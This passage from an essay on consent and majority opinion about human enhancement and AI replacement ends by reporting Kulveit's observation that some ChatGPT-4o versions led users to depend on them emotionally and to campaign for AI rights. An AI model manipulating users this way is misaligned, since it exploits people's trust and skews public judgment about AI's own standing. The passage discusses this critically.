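Majority opinion matters differently in the four futures. If 71% of Americans dislike enhanced humans, that does not settle whether a willing adult may have an implant, because the person who takes most of the risk has agreed to it. The majority may still have good reasons for a ban, such as fearing that people will become unable to refuse enhancement. Replacement would affect everyone, so those willing to accept it cannot consent for the rest. Even if 90% of people accepted it, some 800 million would not have.

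Future surveys may also be harder to interpret. Kulveit notes that some versions of ChatGPT-4o had already persuaded users to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights, without much advance in moral philosophy. If a majority came to favour AI succession after years of talking to AI systems, pollsters would have to find out whether better arguments had changed people's minds or the systems had only become more persuasive.
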